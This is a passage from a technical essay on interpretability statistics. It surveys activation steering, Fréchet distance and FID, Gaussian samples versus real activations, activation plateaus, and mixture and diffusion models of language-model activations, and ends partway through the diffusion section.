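Steering changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations as it runs, for example to move them from a "toxic" class to a "non-toxic" one. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) derives the affine map that does this with the smallest mean squared change. If the steered class only has to match the target class's mean, the map adds μ₁ − μ₀ to every activation, where μ₀ is the steered class's original mean and μ₁ is the target's. This result holds for any distributions and justifies the common practice of adding a fixed steering vector.

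If the covariance must match as well, and both covariance matrices are invertible, the answer is

T(x) = μ₁ + A(x − μ₀), where A = Σ₀^(−1/2) (Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₀^(−1/2).

In one dimension this is T(x) = μ₁ + (σ₁/σ₀)(x − μ₀), which shifts the distribution and rescales its width. The same formula gives the optimal transport map between two Gaussians, which turns one into the other with the least average squared movement.

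For Gaussian classes, the steered activations follow the target distribution exactly, so no later layer could distinguish them from real ones by their distribution. For other shapes, only the mean and covariance are guaranteed to match. Singh and colleagues also prove that, for any distributions, the average squared distance after steering is no smaller between activations of the same class than between activations of different classes. The classes can still be easy to separate. For example, if we steer the standard normal class from the erasure example towards the ±1 class, T leaves every value unchanged.

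Matching the covariance helped in most of their experiments:

| | No steering | Mean only | Mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, BERT-base | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| Gender gap, GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Gender gap, Llama-2-7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |
| Toxic completions, GPT-2 Large | 25% | 16% | 9% |

The gender gap is how much more often a classifier recognises the profession in a biography when the subject is one gender rather than the other. Steering also made text from GPT-2 Large less fluent. The text's perplexity, which is higher when another model predicts the text less well, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 when steering used only the mean, and to 30.7 when it also used the covariance. In a separate test on dialect bias, the two methods did about equally well.

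Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, fit a separate map to each coordinate and ignore correlations between coordinates. This is partly a concession to data, since they have only hundreds of examples. They sort the coordinate's values in each class, pair the smallest with the smallest and so on, and fit a straight line to the pairs. The least-squares slope is r·σ₁/σ₀, where r is the correlation between the sorted lists. (Their printed formula divides by the target's variance instead of the source's, which would not minimise the squared error.)

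If the two classes differ only by a shift and a change of scale, r approaches 1 as the sample grows, and the line agrees with the Gaussian formula. Otherwise, the slope is smaller. For a standard normal source and a ±1 target, r is about 0.80, so the fitted map shrinks every value by a fifth even though the variances already match. The method therefore uses some information about shape, although the map is still a straight line.

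Rescaling made little difference to toxicity. In Gemma-2-2B, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.17% to 0.54% with a shift alone and to 0.56% with the fitted line. Rescaling mattered more for making the model write about a chosen concept. The fitted line worked best at about its calculated strength, while the shift worked best at about 2.5 times its calculated strength. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common falsehoods, the model's accuracy rose from 21.1% to 25.1% with the shift and to 26.0% with the fitted line.

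A later survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), describes a toy experiment by Krasheninnikov and Krueger in which steering functions with more parameters could perform better but needed more data. This fits the results above, since a mean has d numbers to estimate, a covariance matrix has about d²/2, and describing the distribution beyond those two would take even more.

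### The Fréchet distance

The least average squared movement needed to turn one Gaussian into another is their squared Fréchet distance:

F = ‖μ₀ − μ₁‖² + Tr(Σ₀ + Σ₁ − 2(Σ₀Σ₁)^(1/2)),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For other distributions, F is a lower bound. If we pair up samples from any two distributions, the average squared distance within pairs is

‖μ₀ − μ₁‖² + Tr(Σ₀ + Σ₁) − 2Tr(C),

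where C is the covariance between the two members of a pair. Given Σ₀ and Σ₁, Tr(C) can't exceed Tr((Σ₀Σ₁)^(1/2)), so no pairing costs less than F. A positive F therefore proves that two distributions differ, but F = 0 proves only that their means and covariances agree. If we fit a Gaussian to a layer's activations and sample from it, the samples score zero apart from sampling error, whatever the true shape. The same blindness affects researchers who use F to judge more elaborate generators of activations.

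F is best known from the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard score for image generators. It compares real and generated images using 2,048 features from Inception-v3, an image classifier. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) says FID assumes that these features are Gaussian. *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT* (2026) states that an FID of zero means the two distributions agree, which is true only if the features are Gaussian. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) says more accurately that FID compares means and covariances.

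Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, show the problem in two dimensions. They start with four identical Gaussians on top of one another, then move them apart while narrowing each one to keep the overall covariance fixed. The distribution separates into four clusters, but its Fréchet distance from the original Gaussian stays at zero. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero only for identical distributions when the kernel is suitable, rises steadily.

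They also applied three tests of multivariate normality to the Inception features of COCO 30K, a standard set of photographs, and all three gave p-values of practically zero. In a large sample, even a small departure from a Gaussian can produce such p-values, but this departure is also large. Mardia's kurtosis test averages the fourth power of the Mahalanobis distance, and *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (2024) reports a result 19,023 standard deviations from the Gaussian value. Assuming 30,000 images, this implies that the squared Mahalanobis distance has a standard deviation of about 800, compared with 64 for a Gaussian.

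This isn't surprising, since the features come after a ReLU and can't be negative. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) had already found that a normal distribution fits them poorly, but that a normal distribution with its negative values replaced by zero fits reasonably well.

The tests in *Assessing the Distributional Fidelity of Synthetic Chest X-rays* (2025) are much weaker evidence. The paper reports that Inception outputs for two other image collections are highly non-normal, but all four of its Henze–Zirkler statistics are exactly 4,000. By definition, this test returns four times the sample size when the covariance matrix has no inverse. Most likely, each test used 1,000 images for 1,000-dimensional vectors, which is too few to test normality.

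### Does non-normality explain FID's mistakes?

FID can rank worse images above better ones. Jayasumana and colleagues generated images with the text-to-image model Muse, and with a version they stopped early to reduce quality. Human raters preferred the full model in 92.5% of comparisons and the early-stopped one in 6.9%. But FID, where lower is supposed to be better, was 21.4 for the full model and 18.4 for the early-stopped one. FID also improved, from 21.4 to 18.0, when they visibly damaged the full model's images by randomising a fifth of the tokens that encode each image.

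The Gaussian formula may contribute to these mistakes, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Kernel Inception Distance, which uses the same Inception features without assuming they are Gaussian, also rated the early-stopped model as better. Jayasumana and colleagues' proposed replacement matched the raters' judgments, but it uses both CLIP features and MMD, so either change could explain the agreement. The Inception features may be at fault. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* found that the mismatch between FID and image quality depends partly on how spread out the reference images are, and found the same with other features and distances.

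Estimating the covariance causes further errors. In a simulation with 2,048 features, *Demystifying MMD GANs* compared two distributions with a third. FID ranked the wrong one as closer in all 100 trials with 50,000 samples, but ranked them correctly every time with 100,000.

The table lists what a Gaussian shape would add to each method. Its last two rows cover anomaly detection and sampling some coordinates given others.

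| Method | Moments used | What a Gaussian shape would add |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminant probe | Class means, shared covariance | No classifier does better, if the class covariances are equal; error rates follow from Δ |
| LEACE | Class means, pooled covariance | Nonlinear probes fail too, if the class covariances are equal |
| Adding a steering vector | Class means | Steered activations follow the target distribution, if the class covariances are equal |
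| Steering with covariance | Class means and covariances | Steered activations follow the target distribution |
| Fréchet distance | Both means and covariances | Zero means the distributions are identical |
| Mahalanobis distance | Mean and covariance | A chi-squared distribution gives the false-alarm rate |
| Linear prediction of some coordinates from others | Mean and covariance | The prediction is the true conditional average, and the covariance gives the full conditional distribution |

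## Can activations sampled from a fitted Gaussian stand in for real ones?

Researchers have several uses for activations sampled from a fitted Gaussian. If adding a "French" direction to an activation changes the output, a researcher needs to compare that change with the effect of a random direction, which can be obtained by subtracting one sample from another. To test whether a prompt's activation matters, a researcher can replace it with a sample unrelated to the prompt. Samples can also show how later layers respond to their inputs in general, rather than to activations from particular texts.

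A random direction only has to be a plausible change to a real activation. A sample that replaces an activation has to be more realistic, because it goes through the later layers on its own. It has to resemble a real activation in every respect that affects those layers.

### Drawing a sample

To draw a covariance-matched sample, take a vector z of d independent standard normal numbers and compute

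x = μ + Lz,

where L is any matrix with LLᵀ = Σ, such as Σ^(1/2). This reverses whitening. The covariance matrix of Lz is LLᵀ, so x has mean μ and covariance Σ.

An equivalent recipe never computes Σ. Given n real activations x₁, …, xₙ, draw a standard normal number gᵢ for each one and compute

x = μ + (g₁(x₁ − μ) + … + gₙ(xₙ − μ))/√n.

A covariance-matched sample is a random weighted sum of all the activations in the dataset, each with a small weight. It can vary only in directions in which the data vary, so the number of activations, n, should be well above their dimension, d. If the data include a first token with massive activations, every sample will contain a random multiple of that token's vector, so it is safer to leave first tokens out.

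Blending also removes sparse structure. Suppose the projection of the activations onto some direction is 1 for 1% of tokens and 0 for the rest. In samples from the fitted Gaussian, this projection is normal with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.1, so it is negative 46% of the time and practically never reaches 1. If a real activation has 100 features on and 20,000 off, a sample has a small positive or negative amount of every feature and none fully on.

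### Changing one direction and keeping the rest typical

Sometimes the aim is to set one property of an activation, such as its projection vᵀx, to a chosen value c. The rule for doing this while keeping the rest typical is

x′ = x + Σv(c − vᵀx)/(vᵀΣv).

Multiplying both sides by vᵀ confirms that vᵀx′ = c. The rule makes the smallest change, in Mahalanobis distance, that achieves this. Each entry of Σv/(vᵀΣv) is the slope of the best linear prediction of that coordinate from vᵀx, so the rule moves each coordinate by the amount predicted from the change in vᵀx.

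Suppose two coordinates each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and both start at 0. Raising the first to 2 while leaving the second at 0 gives a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4/(1 − 0.8²) = 11.1, which only 0.4% of samples from a two-dimensional Gaussian exceed. The rule also raises the second coordinate to 1.6, which reduces the squared distance to 4, a value that 13.5% of samples exceed.

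When one coordinate moves alone, the squared distance can be much larger in a real layer. For a move of s standard deviations from the mean, it is s²/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the coordinate's variance that the other coordinates predict. If R² is 0.99, a move of two standard deviations gives a squared distance of 400, compared with 4 under the rule.

The rule also connects some methods from the previous section. If v is the discriminant direction Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), then Σv is μ₁ − μ₀, so the most typical way to change a probe's score is to move along the difference between the class means, not along the probe's own direction. This may partly explain why the mass-mean direction changed LLaMA-2-13B's behaviour so much more than the logistic regression direction. LEACE is the same rule with this v and c equal to the average score.

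If x comes from a Gaussian, x′ is an exact sample from the activations whose projection is c. For other distributions, x′ still has projection c, but its remaining coordinates may not match those of real activations. In Rosenthal's pair, where Y is either X or −X, the covariance is zero. Setting X to 2 therefore leaves Y unchanged, although every real point with X = 2 has Y = 2 or Y = −2.

Many interventions ignore even the covariance. In activation patching, researchers copy part of one activation, sometimes a single coordinate, into another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that with enough samples this produces vectors outside the set of natural activations, unless that set is a box aligned with the axes. For example, in a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with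 the second coordinate of the topmost point gives a point at distance r√2 from the centre.

They also found that three common interventions shifted activations away from their natural distribution: adding a difference of means, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a learned subspace. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate pathways that natural inputs never activate, and these may produce the output the researcher expected.

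### Means and midpoints lie inside the shell

Replacing an activation with the layer's mean produces an unrealistic activation even if the layer's activations are exactly Gaussian. With 768 coordinates, as in GPT-2 small, the distance of whitened samples from the mean is about 27.7, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The midpoint of two independent samples has half the variance in every whitened coordinate, so it lies about √384 ≈ 19.6 from the mean, more than 11 standard deviations closer than a typical sample. An average of 30 samples lies about 5 from the mean.

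For Gaussian activations, interpolation is easily fixed by subtracting the mean from both activations, weighting them by cos θ and sin θ instead of 1 − t and t, and adding the mean back. The squared weights add up to 1, so a blend of two independent samples is itself a sample from the same Gaussian. Blending independent real activations this way preserves their mean and covariance but not the shape of their distribution. Halfway between them, the excess kurtosis along every direction is half that of the real activations.

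In a high-dimensional space, independent centred vectors are nearly orthogonal, and the midpoint of two orthogonal vectors of equal length is 29% shorter than they are. High dimension alone therefore moves straight lines between activations away from a sphere. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, suggest the opposite, that such lines mostly stay close to a sphere because the space has so many dimensions. Lines between raw activations can stay near a sphere only if something the activations share, such as a large mean, makes them point in similar directions.

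A simple alternative, called resample ablation, is to copy the replacement activation from another prompt. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) compares this with inserting the mean or noise and considers it probably the most principled choice, because every replacement is a real activation and so has properties such as outlier dimensions. Resampling also measures something different from inserting the mean. If a later layer squares a coordinate that has mean 0 and variance 1, inserting the mean gives an output of 0, while resampling gives an average output of 1.

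Samples from a covariance-matched Gaussian avoid the most obvious problem with using the mean, because their average squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is the same as that of real activations. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network processes them like real activations.

### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested this on GPT-2 small, using the residual stream after the first block at the last token of 10-token web texts. They started from real activations and covariance-matched samples, rotated each one towards a random target while keeping its length fixed, and ran the rest of the network. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the next-token probability distribution after the rotation was from the one before it.

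The predictions barely changed for real activations until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, but they began to change immediately for covariance-matched samples. Heimersheim and Mendel call the flat region around a real activation an activation plateau.

The experiments tested a theory about superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The feature directions can't all be at right angles, so each active feature adds small false signals to others, which a network would need to suppress to compute with these features. A random perturbation adds a little to thousands of features at once, so the same error correction should remove most of its effect. On this account, a covariance-matched sample has no clear division between features that are on and features that are off, so the network may have nothing to correct it towards.

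One reader objected that plateaus don't require superposition. A model that gives correct answers must be insensitive to small differences between similar inputs. For instance, putting different worked examples before the same exam question changes the activations slightly but shouldn't change the answer. Training doesn't reward this consistency around vectors that no text produces. Random perturbations would also have little effect on a network that reads information along a limited number of directions, because the cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions is typically about 0.04.

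This explains why training would favour plateaus, but not how the network creates them. In a quick check, the difference between real and random vectors disappeared when the perturbation came at the twelfth layer instead of the second, so the layers in between must contribute. An October 2025 follow-up on GPT-2 Large found out more by interpolating between the activations of prompts that differ only in their last token:

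- Each successive layer flattened the plateaus further and sharpened the boundary between them.
- Holding the outputs of the MLP blocks constant eliminated the plateaus, while doing the same to the attention blocks had little effect.
- The MLP blocks were most sensitive to their inputs near the boundary.
- A version of the model without LayerNorm had almost identical plateaus.

These results fit both error correction and ordinary learned robustness. Which explanation is right hardly matters for whether Gaussian samples can stand in for real activations. Either way, GPT-2 responds differently to real activations than to Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance, so the difference must come from other properties of the distribution.

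### Sensitive directions and a flawed baseline

In their second experiment, Heimersheim and Mendel always started from a real activation and varied the direction in which they moved it. Moving it towards another real activation changed GPT-2's predictions sooner than moving it towards a covariance-matched sample. This suggested that the model is more sensitive to combinations of real features than to random directions with the same covariance.

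Isotropic directions, which are equally likely to point anywhere, had far less effect than either. We would expect this if later layers respond mainly to high-variance directions. In the earlier power-law example, the top ten of 768 principal directions hold 41% of the variance, but an isotropic direction has on average only 1.3% of its squared length in those ten.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that the comparison between real and sampled targets was flawed because it partly measured the effect of removing the original activation. The direction from the original activation a to a target b is proportional to b − a, so moving along it also subtracts a. If a and b are orthogonal and equally long, half of the direction's squared length comes from subtracting a.

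The improved baselines leave out the original activation. One uses the difference between two covariance-matched samples, and the other the difference between two unrelated real activations. For about 2 million tokens, the experiment moved the residual stream activation at layer 6 by up to 101 units. Two real activations are on average 82 units apart. Directions computed by subtracting the original activation had larger effects than those computed without it. With the new baselines, real and covariance-matched directions had nearly the same average effect, and covariance-matched directions still had a larger effect than isotropic ones.

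Heimersheim later added a note to the original post saying that the flaw may largely explain its sensitive-direction result. But the original experiment subtracted the starting activation from both real and sampled targets, and the real ones still had more effect, so the explanation is incomplete. Perhaps replacing one coherent activation with another changes the predictions more than replacing it with a blend. That would be a property of whole activations and wouldn't make the directions special.

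The new baselines also changed the interpretation of errors in sparse autoencoders, because the earlier isotropic baseline had been too weak. Wes Gurnee had reported in March 2024 that substituting an autoencoder's reconstruction for an activation changed GPT-2's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in an isotropic random direction. This made the errors look pathological, as if concentrated in unusually harmful directions. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the comparison, but found that covariance-matched directions generally had effects much closer to those of the reconstruction errors. The effects were nearly equal at layer 6, but the match varied between layers.

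They also tested individual directions from the autoencoders' dictionaries. All had more effect than isotropic directions, but only some had more effect than covariance-matched ones. The effect was larger for autoencoders that use fewer features at a time. Having more effect than an isotropic direction is therefore weak evidence that a feature direction is special, since a random direction with the right covariance would too.

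### Samples built from sparse autoencoder features

If blending removes sparse structure, adding together a realistic number of features might work better. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, using latents, the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. They replaced the latents active in a real activation with others of the same strengths. In one version they chose the replacements at random, and in another they chose latents that are active about as often as the originals. In the most elaborate version, they also tried to reproduce each latent's angle to the strongest one.

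To measure sensitivity, they moved 1,000 real activations towards each kind of target and recorded the step at which the final-layer activation changed fastest. They ran the test with steps of fixed length and with steps proportional to the distance to the target. "Gap" is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the results for real targets, so lower is more realistic:

| Target | Average step, fixed length | Gap | Average step, proportional | Gap |
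|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41 | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| Covariance-matched sample | 52 | 0.44 | 65 | 0.62 |
| Random latents | 51 | 0.39 | 55 | 0.19 |
| Latents matched for frequency | 50 | 0.31 | 57 | 0.27 |
| Latents matched for frequency and angle | 43 | 0.11 | 56 | 0.22 |

With steps of fixed length, the angle-matched samples are easily the most realistic. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real activation isn't just a "bag" of latents and that the relationships between latents matter. But some targets are further away than others, which affects the fixed-length results. When the steps are proportional to distance, random latents do slightly better than angle-matched ones, so the experiment is weak evidence about relationships between latents. Covariance-matched samples are the least realistic under both measures. Each direction in this experiment is a target minus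 the original activation, so the table compares whole targets and doesn't contradict Lee and Heimersheim's result about directions.

None of the synthetic activations reproduced the plateaus. When Giglemiani and colleagues moved from them towards random targets, the final-layer activation changed sooner than it did when they started from real activations. The angle-matched and covariance-matched samples gave similar results, and the frequency-matched samples did worst. Reconstruction errors explained very little of the difference, so it came mainly from how the samples combined the latents.

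This experiment also addresses a weakness in the original evidence for plateaus. For small perturbations, KL divergence grows with the square of the perturbation's size, so its curve starts flat in any smooth network. Giglemiani and colleagues got a step-shaped KL curve even when they perturbed the activation linearly just before the model's output, so they instead measured the straight-line distance between final-layer activations. On this measure the plateaus are not completely flat, but the distance still grows more slowly around real activations than around synthetic ones.

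### Plateaus and special directions in larger models

Janiak and colleagues found similar plateaus in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, they interpolated between the two prompts' activations after the first layer and measured how the final activation changed. In trained models the change came mostly in a sudden jump, which was sharper in larger models and later in training. In untrained models the change was almost linear, so the plateaus result from training rather than the architecture alone. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

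A preliminary report in March 2026 revisited whether some directions are special, using better candidates. It tested contrastive directions, each the average difference in activations between matched prompts, such as English and Mandarin versions of the same sentences. Moving an activation along these directions took it off the plateau at much smaller angles than moving it along differences between random activations. Directions from sparse autoencoders mostly behaved like the random ones.

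Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, went on to compare directions with mixtures of themselves. They model the response to a perturbation δ as an increasing function of

w₁|f₁ᵀδ|^p + w₂|f₂ᵀδ|^p + …,

where the f's are directions, the w's are their sensitivities and p is an exponent to estimate. If p is 2, this is a quadratic function and can't favour more directions than the space has dimensions. If p is larger, the network responds more to a perturbation concentrated on one of the directions than to an equally long one spread over several. An even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a pure one to have the same effect. That is about 5% longer for p = 2.3 and 41% longer as p goes to infinity.

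They perturbed the residual stream at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, where they did find plateaus, and estimated p for many pairs of directions:

| Directions | Average p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Most active autoencoder latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Found by searching for a large effect | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Random differences of real activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
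| Principal axes | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Isotropic | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The result for contrastive directions held in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily to about 2. They don't treat a high p as proof that a direction is a feature, because preliminary searches for directions with high p also found some that didn't behave like features.

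The random differences are the most relevant to Gaussian sampling. Each is an average of 30 differences between randomly paired activations. This averaging divides the excess kurtosis by 60, so each random difference should be close to a covariance-matched Gaussian direction. Their p of about 2 suggests that the network doesn't respond specially to such directions, as expected of a control. They differ from contrastive directions mainly in lacking a common concept, so covariance alone can't explain the higher p of contrastive directions.

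### Telling samples from real activations in current models

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) compared real and sampled activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Their simplest test measures how much an activation's length grows as it passes through part of the network. Real activations usually grow moderately. Covariance-matched samples grow less, and at many layers they shrink. The shrinking is surprising because it requires the layers' updates to point partly against the activation, whereas an unrelated update in thousands of dimensions would be nearly orthogonal to the activation and make it longer.

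In a second test, Finlayson and colleagues rotated one activation into another and measured how quickly the output of a later layer changed along the way. Between two real activations, they found a barrier where small rotations had an unusually large effect, similar to the boundary between plateaus. They generally found no barrier between two covariance-matched samples. This fits the blending recipe, since two blends of a whole dataset have little content to distinguish them.

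The table gives the AUROC for each test, which is the probability that it scores a random real case above a random synthetic one. A score of 0.5 is chance:

| Model | Growth test, best layer | Growth test, last layer tested | Barrier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.555 | 0.963 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.742 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.478 | 0.938 |

The first column slightly overstates the results because it reports the best of about 15 layers, and the growth test was much weaker at some layers. But the growth test uses only one number per activation, so it gives a lower limit on how different the samples are from real activations. The low scores near the end of the networks don't show that the samples are realistic there, because few layers remain to process them differently.

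Finlayson and colleagues also shuffled each coordinate's values independently across real activations. This preserves every coordinate's histogram, including any heavy tails, but destroys the correlations between coordinates. The growth test detected shuffled activations more easily than Gaussian samples at every layer listed for Llama and Qwen, and at most layers for OLMo. Matching the correlations therefore seems to matter more for realism than matching the histograms, although neither was enough alone.

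As the samples passed through more layers, their growth approached that of real activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction that moves samples into more natural regions. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation, because each layer adds its own output to the residual stream and the inserted vector becomes a smaller part of the total.

### Directions are easier to imitate than whole activations

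A quadratic approximation explains why covariance-matched directions do so well in Lee and Heimersheim's comparison. For a small perturbation δ of an activation x, the KL divergence is approximately ½δᵀF(x)δ, where the matrix F(x) describes how sensitive the predictions are to changes at x. Because this expression is quadratic in δ, two sets of perturbations with the same mean and covariance have the same average effect, as long as δ doesn't depend on x. Lee and Heimersheim scaled all their directions to the same length, so the covariances match only approximately, and their longest perturbations were far from small. The effects stayed close anyway, which is encouraging. Subtracting the original activation spoils the comparison because δ then depends on x.

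Covariance-matched directions are therefore a good control for the average effect of a steering vector, a feature direction or a reconstruction error, and a much better one than isotropic directions. The evidence for using them to study thresholds or the largest effects is weaker. If p is above 2, thresholds and the largest effects depend on how concentrated a perturbation is, which the covariance matrix doesn't determine. Also, the only direct comparison with real directions is in GPT-2 small.

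No similar argument applies to whole activations. The network's output isn't a quadratic function of the sampled activation, and the missing plateaus and barriers show that later layers respond to more than the mean and covariance. If replacing a prompt's activation with a Gaussian sample damages the output, the cause could be that the prompt's information was lost or that the sample is unlike real activations. Copying a real activation from another prompt largely avoids this ambiguity. When there is no suitable prompt to copy from, a learned generative model might produce better samples than a Gaussian.

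Ordinary-looking output isn't enough to justify replacing real activations with samples either. Samples come to resemble real activations over several layers, so a model might still write fluent text after processing a sample abnormally in the layers a researcher wants to study.

None of these experiments tested the rule for setting vᵀx to c, so it is harder to judge. The rule moves a real activation along Σv, so a small change is a perturbation in a sensible direction. A large change could take the activation off the plateau, to a point that no text produces. A direct test would compare the edited activations with real ones whose projection is already close to c, using the same growth and barrier measurements.

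## Do richer models of the activation distribution make interventions more realistic?

Samples from a single fitted Gaussian form a smooth cloud that lacks the clusters and sparse features of real activations. Researchers have tried two richer models that could preserve this structure. One is a mixture of thousands of small Gaussians. The other is a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into activations, as image generators turn noise into pictures. Both have improved some interventions, but the published evaluations don't show that a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix would have done worse.

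### Thousands of small Gaussians

The model that Shafran and colleagues fitted to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B is a mixture of factor analysers. It generates an activation by choosing a component k with probability π_k and computing

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε.

Here μ_k is the component's centre, z is a list of R independent standard normal numbers, and the columns of W_k are R directions in which the component varies. The noise ε is independent in each coordinate, with variances in a diagonal matrix Ψ that all components share. Activations from component k are therefore Gaussian with covariance C_k = W_kW_kᵀ + Ψ, and the density of the whole mixture is

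p(x) = π₁N(x; μ₁, C₁) + … + π_K N(x; μ_K, C_K),

where N(x; μ, C) is the density of a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance C.

They set R to 10, so each component for Llama has 4,096 numbers for its centre and 40,960 for its directions, compared with 8.4 million for a full covariance matrix. Some restriction of this kind is necessary because the largest mixtures have 32,000 components and 100 million training activations. That is about 3,125 per component, too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions.

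Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an activation x came from component k:

p(k | x) = π_k N(x; μ_k, C_k) / p(x).

In thousands of dimensions, the probability that an activation x came from a given component is usually close to 0 or 1. Suppose two components have equal weights and covariance matrices with equal determinants, and the squared Mahalanobis distance from x is 4,096 to one centre and 4,116 to the other. The nearer component is then about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as probable as the other, although the squared distances differ by only 0.5%. In practice, the mixture therefore describes an activation as one centre plus an offset from it.

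Shafran and colleagues fitted 12 mixtures, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components, at two layers of each model. One broad region in Llama covers genres of fiction, and its directions separate fantasy and role-playing games, television comedy, and detective stories. A narrow region contains the word "National", with directions for sports leagues, committees and historic registers. Larger mixtures had more of these narrow regions, but most of Llama's regions stayed broad even with 32,000 components. Some concepts spread over several regions. A language model classified 61% of 670 components as sharing a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

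The mixtures also reconstruct activations fairly well from a centre and ten directions. With 32,000 components, their squared error was lower than a sparse autoencoder's at two of the four layers, although the paper's text says the autoencoders did better everywhere. A low squared error shows that a model keeps much of the variation, but it is not evidence that the regions are Gaussian.

### Steering towards a centre

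To steer with the mixture, Shafran and colleagues choose a component and move the activation part of the way to its centre:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ_k.

In the steering tests, each method steered text that began "I think that", using 250 random components or features per layer. GPT-4o-mini scored the results from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept. The final score for each component or feature was the harmonic mean of these two scores at its best steering strength. On Gemma, the mixtures' median score was roughly twice that of sparse autoencoders. On Llama, it was about a third higher overall but lower at the earlier layer. Prompting and ReFT-r1, a supervised steering method, scored higher than both.

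The improvement came from higher concept scores. At all four layers, every mixture scored lower on fluency than the autoencoders and the difference of class means. On Gemma's later layer, for example, the mixtures scored between 0.85 and 0.90, while the other two methods scored 1.00. Because each method used the strength that gave its best combined score, the mixtures may have steered more strongly. But these results don't show that their steered activations are more realistic. Larger mixtures reconstructed activations more accurately but didn't consistently steer better.

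The steering rule also makes activations atypical under the mixture model itself. If x already belongs to component k, moving it halfway to the centre halves its Mahalanobis distance from that centre, putting it well inside the thin shell where nearly all of the component's samples lie. The affine steering described earlier would avoid this for Gaussian regions by matching the covariance as well as the mean, but the paper doesn't test it.

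### Does the mixture matter for localisation?

Localisation means finding the part of an activation that carries a particular variable, such as the continent a city is in. A method passes the test if changing that part changes the model's answer in the expected way. Shafran and colleagues used two sets of tasks, one on facts about places and one on the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. They also tried a single factor analyser with the same number of directions as one component of the mixture. The table gives percentage scores, with distributed alignment search (DAS) as the best supervised method:

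| Task | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | One factor analyser | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma | 70.0 | 71.7 | Same as mixture | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Continent, Llama | 74.0 | 70.6 | Same as mixture | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Answer position, Gemma | 77.9 | 64.9 | 35.0 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Answer position, Llama | 74.3 | 65.6 | 34.8 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

On the place tasks, a single Gaussian did as well as a mixture of many, so the mixtures' advantage over sparse autoencoders can't come from dividing the activations into regions. It may come partly from the training data, since the small mixtures in these tests (25 to 250 components) were trained on the benchmark's own examples, whereas the autoencoders were general-purpose.

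The single factor analyser scored only 35% on the multiple-choice task, but this is only weak evidence for the mixture, because the analyser probably failed from having too few directions. It had at most 50, while the mixture had thousands across its components. PCA, which uses only one overall covariance matrix, scored 77.9% on Gemma and beat the mixture on Llama. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix would not be limited to so few directions.

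### A diffusion model of activations

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, make no assumption about regions or directions. They collected one billion residual-stream activations from web text at the middle layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, leaving out the start-of-text token, and did the same for an 8-billion-parameter model. They standardised each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1.

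During training, each activation x is mixed with Gaussian noise ε in a random proportion t between 0 and 1:

x_t = (1 − t)x + tε.

The network receives x_t and t and predicts ε − x, the direction from the activation to the noise. The training loss is the mean squared error of this prediction. To generate an activation, the procedure starts with pure noise at t = 1 and takes small steps against the predicted direction until t = 0. The network treats every token separately, so it can't represent dependence between the activations of neighbouring tokens.

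If activations were exactly Gaussian, the best possible network would be a linear map. Along a principal axis where the standardised activations have variance λ, it would predict

ε − x ≈ x_t · (t − (1 − t)λ) / ((1 − t)²λ + t²).

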